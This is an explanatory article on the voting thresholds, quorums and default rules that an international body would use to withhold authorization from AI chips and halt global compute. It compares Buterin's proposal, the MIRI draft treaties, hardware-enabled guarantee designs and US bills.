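# Voting and quorum rules for halting global AI compute

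## Chip authorization and the vote to withhold it

Companies train and run advanced AI systems in large data centers filled with AI accelerators, which are specialized processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Several researchers have proposed building a lock into these chips so that they work only with a current authorization, a signed permission with an expiry date. An international body would issue a new authorization at regular intervals. If the body withheld it from every chip in the scheme, most of the world's AI computing would stop. This is called a halt, and restoring the authorization afterwards is called resuming.

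No global body exists to vote on withholding authorization from AI chips. Anyone who founded one would have to decide how many members must agree, whether some votes count for more than others, and whether the chips keep running in a week when the members reach no agreement.

The chips subject to the scheme are called covered chips. Proposals generally include industrial hardware and exclude laptops and phones. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) favor putting the control in the accelerator because very few firms make up its supply chain and developers need huge quantities of accelerators to train a leading model. A restriction inside the chip also prevents violations that an inspector could only find later.

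### How a chip could check for permission

In Petrie and colleagues' design, the accelerator and a small security processor share a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, so it can stop the accelerator by cutting off the data. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detector wipes the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

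The check needs only ordinary digital signatures. A signer keeps secret the private key needed to produce a valid signature and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to verify the signature. Suppose the factory stores the public key in the security processor. Each week the signer signs a short message permitting chips to run until a certain date. The processor verifies the signature, compares the date with its own clock and sets a timer. If the timer runs out before a new valid message arrives, the processor blocks the accelerator.

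An owner who wanted to keep running without authorization could attack the clock, feed the processor an old message, or try to remove the processor from the circuit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore lists accurate timekeeping and resistance to physical attack as requirements. Some existing devices provide a partial model for rejecting old messages, since they refuse any firmware (the low-level code that runs a component) whose version number is not higher than the one in secure memory.

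The authorizing body has to send a message to the chip, but the chip does not have to report anything back. Petrie and colleagues think such chips could work even in a facility with no outside network connection.

The interval between required authorizations determines how quickly a halt takes effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might need a new signed update every three months, with the interval adjustable. After a body stops signing updates, the last chips could keep running for up to three months at that interval, or up to a week if updates were weekly.

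A single signer with one key could decide alone, so these designs divide the power. Petrie and colleagues propose that the security processor accept an update only if k of n authorized parties have signed it. They call this a quorum, but in voting terms it is a threshold, the number of votes a decision needs. A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid.

A processor can check that k of n members have approved in two ways. It can store n public keys and look for k separate signatures, or the members can use a threshold signature, a single signature that is valid only if at least k of the n key holders contribute. Threshold schemes usually divide the secret key using the fact that two points determine a straight line. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder has one point on the line. Any two holders can find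 the key, but a single holder learns nothing about it, because lines through that one point cross the axis at every height. For k = 3 the line becomes a parabola, and in general a curve of degree k − 1. In threshold signing, the k holders combine their shares into a signature without ever putting the key together in one place.

Under both methods, the chip either receives a valid authorization or does not, and it receives no vote tally. A no vote, an abstention and a lost key therefore have the same effect on it.

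### Buterin's soft pause

The proposal with the plainest voting rule is a hardware scheme in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. His first choice for dealing with dangerous AI is legal liability, but he would support the hardware scheme if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period. Industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that let the hardware keep running only if three major international bodies all signed an authorization each week. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation. The same signatures would work on every device, so there would be no practical way to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others.

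If the message that the three bodies sign names a week but no serial number, a signature that works for one chip works for every chip, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. The bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures to a favored customer. As an optional remedy, Buterin mentions having the chip also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read.

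Buterin's main reason for wanting a switch to halt AI compute is that near-superintelligent AI might start to do things that risk catastrophe, and people would then want to slow the transition. He thinks even a short delay would be very valuable, because a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. Until that moment, he argues, the mere existence of the switch would do developers little harm.

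He also thinks that regulating hardware would hold up better than regulating models by their training cost. California's SB-1047, a bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, looked fragile to him after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very good model for $6 million. The quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, so cutting that power by 90% or 99%, a factor of 10 or 100, ought to matter whatever the next method is.

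Other reasons concern limits on the power itself. Because the goal is to cut compute by 90–99%, not 100%, the scheme doesn't require kill switches in laptops or harsh measures against small countries. Fetching a signature every week would be a nuisance, so there would be pressure not to extend the scheme to consumers. Random inspections could verify compliance. It would also be hard to exempt anyone. This matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely to cause a disaster, and because governments that write safety rules tend to exempt their own militaries.

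Buterin wants the limit to apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States gain a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept a cap. His essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (late November 2026) makes a related case against a plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a few safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves at the brink, and release a safer AI just before their rivals catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as open racing by people who are sure they are the good guys, though he claims only medium confidence in that view. If he is right, the authorizing body's membership matters as well as its voting rules.

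Under the all-or-nothing rule, a member alarmed by one laboratory cannot stop that laboratory alone. It must stop everybody's covered chips, including those doing harmless and useful work. The essay does not dwell on this drawback, which may make members slow to act when they should and makes every mistaken halt as damaging as a halt can be. The claim that the switch does little harm while unused also assumes that all three signatures arrive every week without fail. Under the three-of-three rule, a single missing signature stops the chips by accident.

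Buterin does not name the three bodies, explain how each would reach its decision, or say why all three must agree rather than two. He calls both liability and the hardware pause "only temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do about five years earlier. He still supported the idea of a pause in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers. Buterin replied that governments and engineers should instead build a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90–99%, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*.

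### How far the hardware has come

The published engineering work consists of design studies and early prototypes. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. They were confident that some version of the design was feasible, but not that it could be made secure enough without raising its price and reducing its performance.

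Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. By their own estimates, that would be hard for a lock built into the chip. Adding the lock to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest. A manufacturer that started in April 2025 would reach that point at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and one that starts in December 2026 would reach it between about 2030 and 2034. On these figures, a vote taken today could not halt most frontier computing through built-in locks.

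Other options would be faster to deploy but less secure. Engineers could retrofit a security processor to existing machines, perhaps in place of the network card, but an attacker might find it easier to detach. Petrie and Aarne also think it may be possible to write new firmware for existing accelerators that requires occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. This could be the fastest option, but it would rely on whatever protection the chip already has, and outside auditors would find it harder to check that proprietary hardware works as its maker claims.

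### Two errors and four kinds of rule

A body with this power can make two kinds of error. A false halt stops computing when continuing would have been safe. It deprives people of computing they rely on, and if it happens often enough, they will presumably lose patience with the scheme. A missed halt lets computing continue when that is dangerous, and some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI could not be undone. Better information could reduce both errors, but with the same members and the same information, a rule that makes halting easier will produce more false halts and fewer missed ones. The choice of rule therefore depends on how bad one thinks each error is.

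The rules on offer fall into four families. Under simple majority a decision needs more than half the votes. A supermajority rule sets the threshold higher, commonly at two thirds or three quarters. Under weighted voting members' votes count unequally, perhaps by population, by money paid in, or by the amount of computing each member has. Consensus lets any one member's objection block a decision. (A quorum requirement can accompany any of them.)

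The effect of all these rules for passing a decision depends on whether members are voting to keep the chips running or to stop them. That determines the default, which is what happens when no decision passes. In a default-lapse design, such as Buterin's scheme, the authorization expires unless a vote renews it, while in a default-continue design the chips keep running unless a vote stops them.

### How many members can cause a halt

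Take a default-lapse body with n members, in which renewal needs k votes. Suppose m members withhold theirs. Then n − m votes are left, and renewal passes as long as n − m is at least k. It fails once n − m has dropped to k − 1, that is, once m has reached n − k + 1. So the smallest group that can cause a halt, the blocking minority for renewal, has

n − k + 1 members.

If renewing the chips' authorization takes k votes in a body of n members, n − k + 1 members can halt the chips by withholding their votes. When all three members of a three-member body must vote to renew, any one of them can halt the chips (3 − 3 + 1 = 1). When only two of the three must, it takes two. In a body of fifteen that renews by a simple majority of eight, it takes eight (15 − 8 + 1 = 8). If the founders raise the renewal threshold to two thirds, or ten votes, six members are enough.

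Requiring a supermajority to renew chip authorization makes a halt easier, though people usually think of supermajorities as a safeguard against drastic action. Each vote added to the renewal requirement reduces the number needed to halt by one. If renewal takes ten votes out of fifteen, six members, or 40% of the body, can cause a halt by withholding theirs.

Under default-continue the arithmetic is direct. If stopping the chips needs ten votes of fifteen, ten members must agree to stop them. The same rules therefore give quite different results under the two defaults:

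| Votes the rule requires | Members who can cause a halt, if the vote is to renew (default-lapse) | Members who can cause a halt, if the vote is to stop (default-continue) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 of 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 of 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 of 15 | 1 | 15 |

Unanimity is the extreme case, and requiring it has opposite effects in the two designs. Any one member can stop the chips if renewal must be unanimous, but if a halt must be unanimous, one member can keep them running even when the other fourteen want to stop. A diplomat who calls for unanimity because the matter is grave, without saying which vote it applies to, leaves open whether the chips should be easy or nearly impossible to stop.

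Simple majority is the only rule in the table that requires the same number of votes to halt the chips under either default, and only if the body has an odd number of members. In a body of sixteen, a majority is nine, so eight members (16 − 9 + 1) can block authorization. A tied vote therefore halts the chips under default-lapse but leaves them running under default-continue.

When all fifteen members of a body vote, requiring ten votes to renew chip authorization is equivalent to requiring six votes to stop the chips, since either rule lets six members force a halt. The default matters when members are absent, because an absence counts toward a halt under default-lapse and toward continued operation under default-continue. If five members are absent and one objects, a default-lapse body halts the chips because renewal gets at most nine of the ten votes it needs. A default-continue body keeps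 them running because only one of the six votes needed to stop them has been cast.

Under weighted voting, a group of members can halt the chips by withholding their votes if their combined weight is more than W − Q, where W is the total weight and Q is the weight needed to renew. For example, if the total is 100 units and renewal needs 60, one member with 41 units can cause a halt alone, and so can several small members whose weights add up to 41.

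A separate quorum also lets members block a renewal by not attending. In a body of fifteen with a quorum of twelve, four absences make the vote invalid, even if the other eleven members all favor renewal. In a k-of-n signature scheme, the threshold already makes absence count against renewal, because a member who does not take part does not sign.

The number of votes needed to halt the chips also depends on the voting rules inside each signatory. Buterin's three signers are institutions with members of their own. Suppose each has fifteen members, whether people or governments, and signs by simple majority. Under three of three, eight members of one institution can then stop every covered chip by withholding its signature. Those eight are fewer than a fifth of the forty-five members, but ending the halt takes at least twenty-four votes, eight in each institution. "Three of three" describes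 only how the institutions' signatures combine, so someone could agree to it without noticing how small a group inside one institution could decide the matter.

### Who holds the power at the end of 2026

No one currently holds a vote to withhold chip authorization. The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything like such a vote. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. China's account of the leaders' meeting that month mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

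ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree almost word for word. The formal result was a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The channel might one day be useful to an authorizing body, since its members would need to hear about an incident before they could vote to halt over it. But exchanging views does not commit either government to stopping any chips.

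In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. The US government said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two rounds of talks have produced a dialogue and general statements about guardrails.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a more ambitious plan, an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI, built around a coalition led by the United States and China. In early December, people were still arguing over whether to seek such a deal at all. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just written that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's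 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

If such a negotiation ever led to an authorizing body with only those two governments as equal members, it would have very few voting rules to choose from, because a majority of two members is the same as unanimity. Requiring both signatures for each renewal would let either government stop the chips of both, while requiring only one would mean that the chips stopped only if both governments refused to sign.

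## The voting rules written into draft treaties and chip designs

Two draft treaties linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contain unusually complete voting rules for an international AI authority. Both ban large training runs, the long computations in which developers build new models, and set up a body that can tighten or loosen the ban or grant exceptions. Neither creates a regular vote on chip authorization. The two drafts date from 2025, and their voting rules are very different.

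### A council of fifteen

The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with methods like today's. The drafters offer the treaty as an illustration and call many of its numbers best guesses.

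Governments that joined would found an International Superintelligence Agency. They would all meet in a conference at least once a year, where each would have one vote and a majority of members would form a quorum. An executive council of fifteen members would make most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would automatically have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members from across the world's regions for two-year terms. A technical secretariat under a director-general would do the daily work.

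Each council member has one vote, and the permanent members have no veto. A quorum is ten members, or two thirds of the council. Appointing or recalling the director-general takes a two-thirds majority. Nearly everything else takes a simple majority, including a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. On matters of substance, the members must first try to reach consensus. If they have not reached it after 24 hours, they vote, and a proposed change passes if a majority of members "present and voting" support it.

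Under these rules, just six members, or 40% of the council, can pass a restriction when ten attend and all of them vote. At the United Nations, "present and voting" normally excludes members who abstain. If the agency followed that practice, a restriction could pass by two votes to one in a meeting where seven of the ten abstained. The ten elected members could also hold a valid meeting without any permanent members, so six of them could change the limits on American and Chinese training while both governments were absent. To prevent this by boycotting the meeting, the five permanent members would need one elected member to stay away with them.

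If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of forbidden research, without waiting for the council. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Suppose nine members want to keep an emergency restriction and six want it gone. If all fifteen attend, the restriction survives by nine votes to six. If the six stay away, the council lacks a quorum and cannot vote, so the restriction lapses. Six opponents can therefore end the restriction by staying away, while defeating it in a full meeting where everyone votes would take eight. The draft neither allows nor forbids the director-general to reissue a lapsed restriction the next morning. This omission matters because a director-general who could reissue it every month would hardly need the council.

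The treaty sets a different default for individual training runs, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no approval for runs below 10²². Governments must report anything in between to the agency before it starts. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run counts as approved. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, as often as it likes, though the government concerned may appeal against excessive delay.

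The council can exempt certain activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, by a two-thirds vote, provided the director-general judges them safe. If that means two thirds of all fifteen members, an exemption needs ten votes and six members can block it. But the council can change the general training limit by a simple majority when the secretariat proposes it, which weakens the two-thirds requirement. Eight members, too few to exempt a single medical model, might be able to raise the limit for everyone. Opponents could object that the change altered the treaty's purpose and therefore required an amendment.

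The draft sets no clear voting rule for the two powers closest to a halt. When monitoring reveals worrying behavior, the agency can order a pause in a training run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. When the agency cannot verify what AI hardware is doing, the owner must power the hardware off. The draft assigns both powers to the agency as a whole and does not specify whether the secretariat can use them alone or the council must vote. If the agency decided that it could no longer verify any large cluster, the effect of the second power would be very close to a halt.

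Any state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or attack the hardware as a last resort. It needs no council vote beforehand, so a member that loses a vote can still act, but the council reviews the action.

### Two governments, each with a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) kept the training limits and much of the text but replaced the council of fifteen with a council of two, the United States and China. The two may admit others later. Until then, other governments can join the agreement and attend council discussions by invitation, but they have no vote. The council decides by consensus, so with two members it has little need for a quorum rule, and the draft contains none. The draft also drops the conference of all members.

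Every "proactive" council decision requires consensus. Either of the two governments can also veto decisions of the technical body, which takes over the secretariat's work. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 also describes a council that acts by unanimous consensus, even when it approves a challenge inspection. Read literally, that would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country use its own intelligence services to verify compliance independently.

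Scher and colleagues argue for a council of two partly because no agreement could work without the United States and China, which would have an outsized say whatever the text said. They also think the agreement will be most flexible if few parties have to consent to changes, and they want the technical body to be able to move fast, subject to either country's veto. They see the need for consensus as a strength when it comes to relaxing the limits, since one government under short-term pressure cannot relax them alone. They take no position on who else should sit on the council and leave that to bargaining.

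The argument from flexibility holds only while the two governments agree. They can then settle a matter in a phone call, which fifteen governments cannot do. If they disagree, either one can block any proposal, whereas a single dissenter among fifteen rarely changes the result.

The effect of a deadlock depends on the clause. Suppose the director-general, alarmed by a test, cuts the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and the United States wants to keep the lower limit but China does not. The limit returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days, or possibly sooner, because the text doesn't make clear whether a veto can end an emergency change early. In the fifteen-member council, the same dispute would have gone to a majority vote.

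By contrast, a mid-sized run can start only if American and Chinese inspectors are both at the site and both approve in writing, so either a disagreement or an inspector's absence blocks the run. Scher and colleagues give no reason in their notes for replacing silent approval with written approval, though the change fits their assumption that neither country will trust the other. The rule affects fairly modest projects. They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

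The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP has no expiry date in either draft, so it stays in force during any deadlock. But a fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, after two years of deadlock, a run just under the limit would achieve what took nine times as much computing at the start. Both drafts restrict the research behind such improvements, which should slow this change if the restrictions work.

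The November draft also comes closer than its predecessor to an off switch in the chips. Its list of possible verification methods includes remote deactivation, which would let the council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. Disabling chips appears to count as a proactive decision, which would require both governments to agree, so either could block a shutdown of its own data centers.

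In their notes, Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install mutual killswitches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Alternatively, every new AI chip could contain a lock that needs continuing approval from several parties, who would stop approving the chips of a country that left the agreement. The notes do not specify how many approvals the lock should need. Both measures are meant to deter withdrawal, so they would target one country's chips. A vote to halt computing worldwide would be a different use of similar hardware, and a permanent killswitch would suit it badly because computing could not resume afterwards.

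### Votes on what a chip may do

Engineers have worked out in more detail than treaty drafters how members would vote through the chip itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers accelerators with a built-in security processor that enforces a ruleset, a program that controls which computations the chip will run. The ruleset might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. Members of the agreement vote by signing updates to the ruleset, so they control what the chips may do as well as whether they run.

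Aarne and Petrie describe a configuration they consider simple and probably workable, in which a small set of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Updates expire after a set time, as in Petrie and colleagues' design. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, fewer of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

If three of five approvers can extend the existing rules but all five must agree to a new one, a single approver can block a new rule, however urgent the others think it is. Three approvers can stop every chip by refusing to extend the existing rules, since only two signatures are then left. Oddly, tightening the rules therefore takes more votes than shutting everything down, and an alarmed majority that is blocked by one objection can still shut down every chip or threaten to.

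Aarne and Petrie want consensus for new rules because it makes abuse difficult. A group of states could not use the chips to pursue its own political aims if any other approver could refuse to sign. They admit that consensus also lets the most risk-tolerant approver effectively set the risk tolerance of the whole system. Adding approvers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a lot of risk. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

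The main alternative is to let k of n votes change the rules. States could have unequal numbers of votes, and even large companies might bargain for some. But the winning side could target a particular country, for instance by throttling a type of chip or model used mainly there, over a political quarrel or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, which would in effect make them approvers.

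They put the blocking minority at n − k votes, but it is n − k + 1, as it is for renewals. A negotiator who relied on the lower figure would be one vote short of a veto.

They also see some merit in letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could restrain a country that was gathering too much power. Governments might accept such a rule if none of them knew which would be outvoted. That much uncertainty seems unlikely when the United States and China are so far ahead in AI.

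#### Expiry and extension

Updates expire so that owners cannot keep running old rules. Early versions might last only a month, in case someone found a bug, and later versions might last longer. Without expiry, the members would have to ask chip owners to prove which version they were running and threaten those who refused. An owner could still delay installing a stricter update until rivals had installed it, and so be the last one able to break the new rule.

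The drawback is that failed negotiations would lock every chip, so any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules. By refusing to sign, it could disable everyone else's chips and keep computing alone. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which one missing signature stops the chips.

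Extensions reduce that danger, but it is hard to decide how many signatures they should need. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could threaten to stop the chips and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, the chips would stop only when all three refused.

Requiring few approvals makes cheating easier. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter update after new evidence of danger. One of them could then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centers, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Chips could report which version they have loaded, but a government could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarded processor that numbers every signature and does not produce two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

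Aarne and Petrie also consider dropping extensions and embracing the veto. AI development would then require the consent of every major stakeholder, which might seem fair for a technology that could endanger everyone. Buterin's three-of-three rule has the same effect. Aarne and Petrie find the idea more feasible if chips for research can be separated from chips that run existing services, so that a veto stops the research without affecting hospitals and banks.

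They suggest the opposite rule for a different mechanism, operating licenses that can switch off particular users' chips. A license from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect users very well against political abuse, but it would work poorly in an emergency, because one state that disagreed with the halt, or profited from continuing, could keep the chips running.

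#### A floor under the halt

A chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions that no vote can take away, instead of stopping completely. Small clusters with slow connections to other machines might still be allowed to run any computation, and any cluster might be allowed to run models that the authorities had previously confirmed to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights.

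The baseline makes a false halt less damaging, so a member gains less leverage by threatening one. If most ordinary uses survived, the system might not need extensions, and states might more readily accept a rule that let others outvote them. Major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of advanced research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. The first body to hold this power might therefore be able to choose only between full operation and a complete stop, when its members had the least experience of using it.

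Another idea is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It is fairly easy to build because updates only need to be optional. Owners will install the ones that give them new freedoms and ignore the rest. They would not have to fear abusive rules later. But nobody could tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet working after a major incident that convinced governments of the danger but left its extent unclear. The starting rules would forbid every workload above a moderate size, and members would then add exceptions for kinds of computing they had found safe. Each vote to permit something would be irreversible, so a mistake would last as long as the chips. The size limit would also become outdated, for the same reason as the frozen limits in the treaties.

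### Changing the voting rule itself

Founders may want to start with a few countries and add others without replacing the chips. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the same family of hardware, Dalrymple (2025) called for a mechanism that includes "a quorum to change the quorum", where "quorum" again means a threshold. This could let one government or a small group control the rules at first and later hand that power to a wider body.

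The number of signatures needed to change the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. If renewal takes ten of fifteen signatures but eight members can change that requirement, those eight can lower it to eight and then renew. Changing the rule must therefore take at least as many signatures as renewal. If it takes all fifteen, however, one hostile member or one lost key can block any change for the life of the hardware.

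The treaty drafts set different rules for changing their voting procedures. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a change requires an amendment. A third of the member states must support considering it, and a single rejection defeats it. The process is faster if the council recommends the amendment, because a government that does not respond within ninety days counts as having accepted it, but one objection still blocks it. In the November agreement, the United States and China can change the rules between themselves. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them.

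Dalrymple also wanted updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies, so that governments could credibly promise never to restrict some kinds of computing. He wanted updates to be fast, perhaps one every ten minutes, so that the mechanism could be used in an emergency. But a council could spend 24 hours seeking consensus, so this speed would be useful mainly for measures members had agreed on in advance, or for an official with power to act first, like the director-general in the treaty drafts.

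### The rules side by side

In the table, "restricting" means tightening the rules or stopping the chips, and "permitting" means loosening the rules, granting an exception or keeping the chips running.

| Proposal | Who votes | To restrict | To permit | Quorum | If no decision passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Council of 15, one vote each | Director-general alone for 30 days, then a majority of those voting | Two thirds for exemptions; a majority to raise the general limit; silence approves a mid-sized run | 10 of 15 | The ban stays, but emergency restrictions lapse |
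| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Director-general alone for 30 days, then both countries | Both countries' inspectors for a mid-sized run; technical body for exemptions, unless either country vetoes | None | The ban stays, emergency restrictions lapse and mid-sized runs cannot start |
| Aarne and Petrie, basic design | A few major states or blocs | All, for a new rule; enough refusals to block an extension, for a shutdown | All, for a looser rule; a majority, for example, to extend the old rules | No separate rule | Chips lock down or fall back on a baseline |
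| Aarne and Petrie, voting design | States, perhaps with unequal votes | k of n votes for a new rule | k of n votes for a looser rule | No separate rule | As in the basic design |
| Aarne and Petrie, operating licenses | Several major states | All must refuse | Any one | No separate rule | A chip without a license stops |
| Buterin's hardware pause | Three international bodies | Any one | All three | All three must sign | Chips stop |

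If members cannot agree after an alarming discovery, the treaties let the new restriction lapse, and computing continues under the old limits. Under the chip designs, a long enough disagreement stops the machines unless enough members agree to an extension. Anyone who put a treaty council in charge of such chips would have to decide which default prevails. Otherwise, the council could cause a halt by failing to approve a modest restriction.

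Aarne and Petrie include unequal votes in their voting design only as an option. They give no formula for allocating votes, such as the rule at the satellite organization Intelsat that tied votes to investment.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known call for a ban, sets conditions for ending the ban but does not specify who would decide whether they had been met. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Consensus here presumably means wide agreement rather than unanimity. The statement does not specify how wide the agreement must be, which scientists count, or whether public support would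 be measured by a referendum, an election or an opinion poll, so two governments that both accepted it could still disagree about whether its conditions had been met.

Scher and colleagues are more concrete about the evidence. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others are established agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft does not require the council to apply any of these conditions, so the United States and China could lift the ban by consensus before they are met, and either country could keep it in place long afterwards.

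Under the earlier treaty, any member state could block the amendment needed to lift the ban. If the treaty had as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one government out of 191 could block it. The council could still raise the training limits by majority vote, so members who could not repeal the ban might try to weaken it that way.

American bills from 2026 instead leave the decision to a national legislature or agency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, separates a permanent ban from a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval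 before deployment. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Ending the pause thus depends on administrative work. If Congress underfunded the regulator, or its staff never finished the rules, development of the most advanced systems would remain paused without a vote to extend the pause. The ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent, but Congress could repeal it, like any statute, by passing another law.

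The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, has the clearest lifting rule of all. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, limiting new computing capacity without switching off existing chips. Its long title describes a moratorium that lasts until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The operative clause is stricter and requires a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A company therefore could not argue that a later AI law had ended the moratorium by implication. Resuming construction would take the ordinary votes for an act of Congress, and the moratorium would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

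Other proposals leave the decision to experts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a certain amount of computing. It suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit, and that regulators have the power to change it quickly. The panel could adjust the limit whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less computing, and should leave a wide safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. Where it introduces the panel, the paper explains what evidence the experts might use, but not who would appoint them, how many would have to agree, or which limit would apply until they did.

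## Theory: how many votes should stop the chips

The treaty drafts and chip designs require a majority, two thirds or unanimity, but none includes a calculation of what the threshold should be. Voting theory can be used to calculate one if all members want the chips to stop when continuing is dangerous and to run when it is safe. Members then disagree only because they judge the danger differently, and each vote is evidence about the danger. Real governments also have their own interests, which limits how much the theory can settle.

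### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. A majority is then more likely to be right the more members there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased toward the truth.

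Suppose each member is right 70% of the time. In a group of three, the majority is right if all three members are (probability 0.343) or exactly two are (0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. In a group of fifteen, the majority is right 95.0% of the time. If each member is right only 30% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of fifteen is right 5% of the time.

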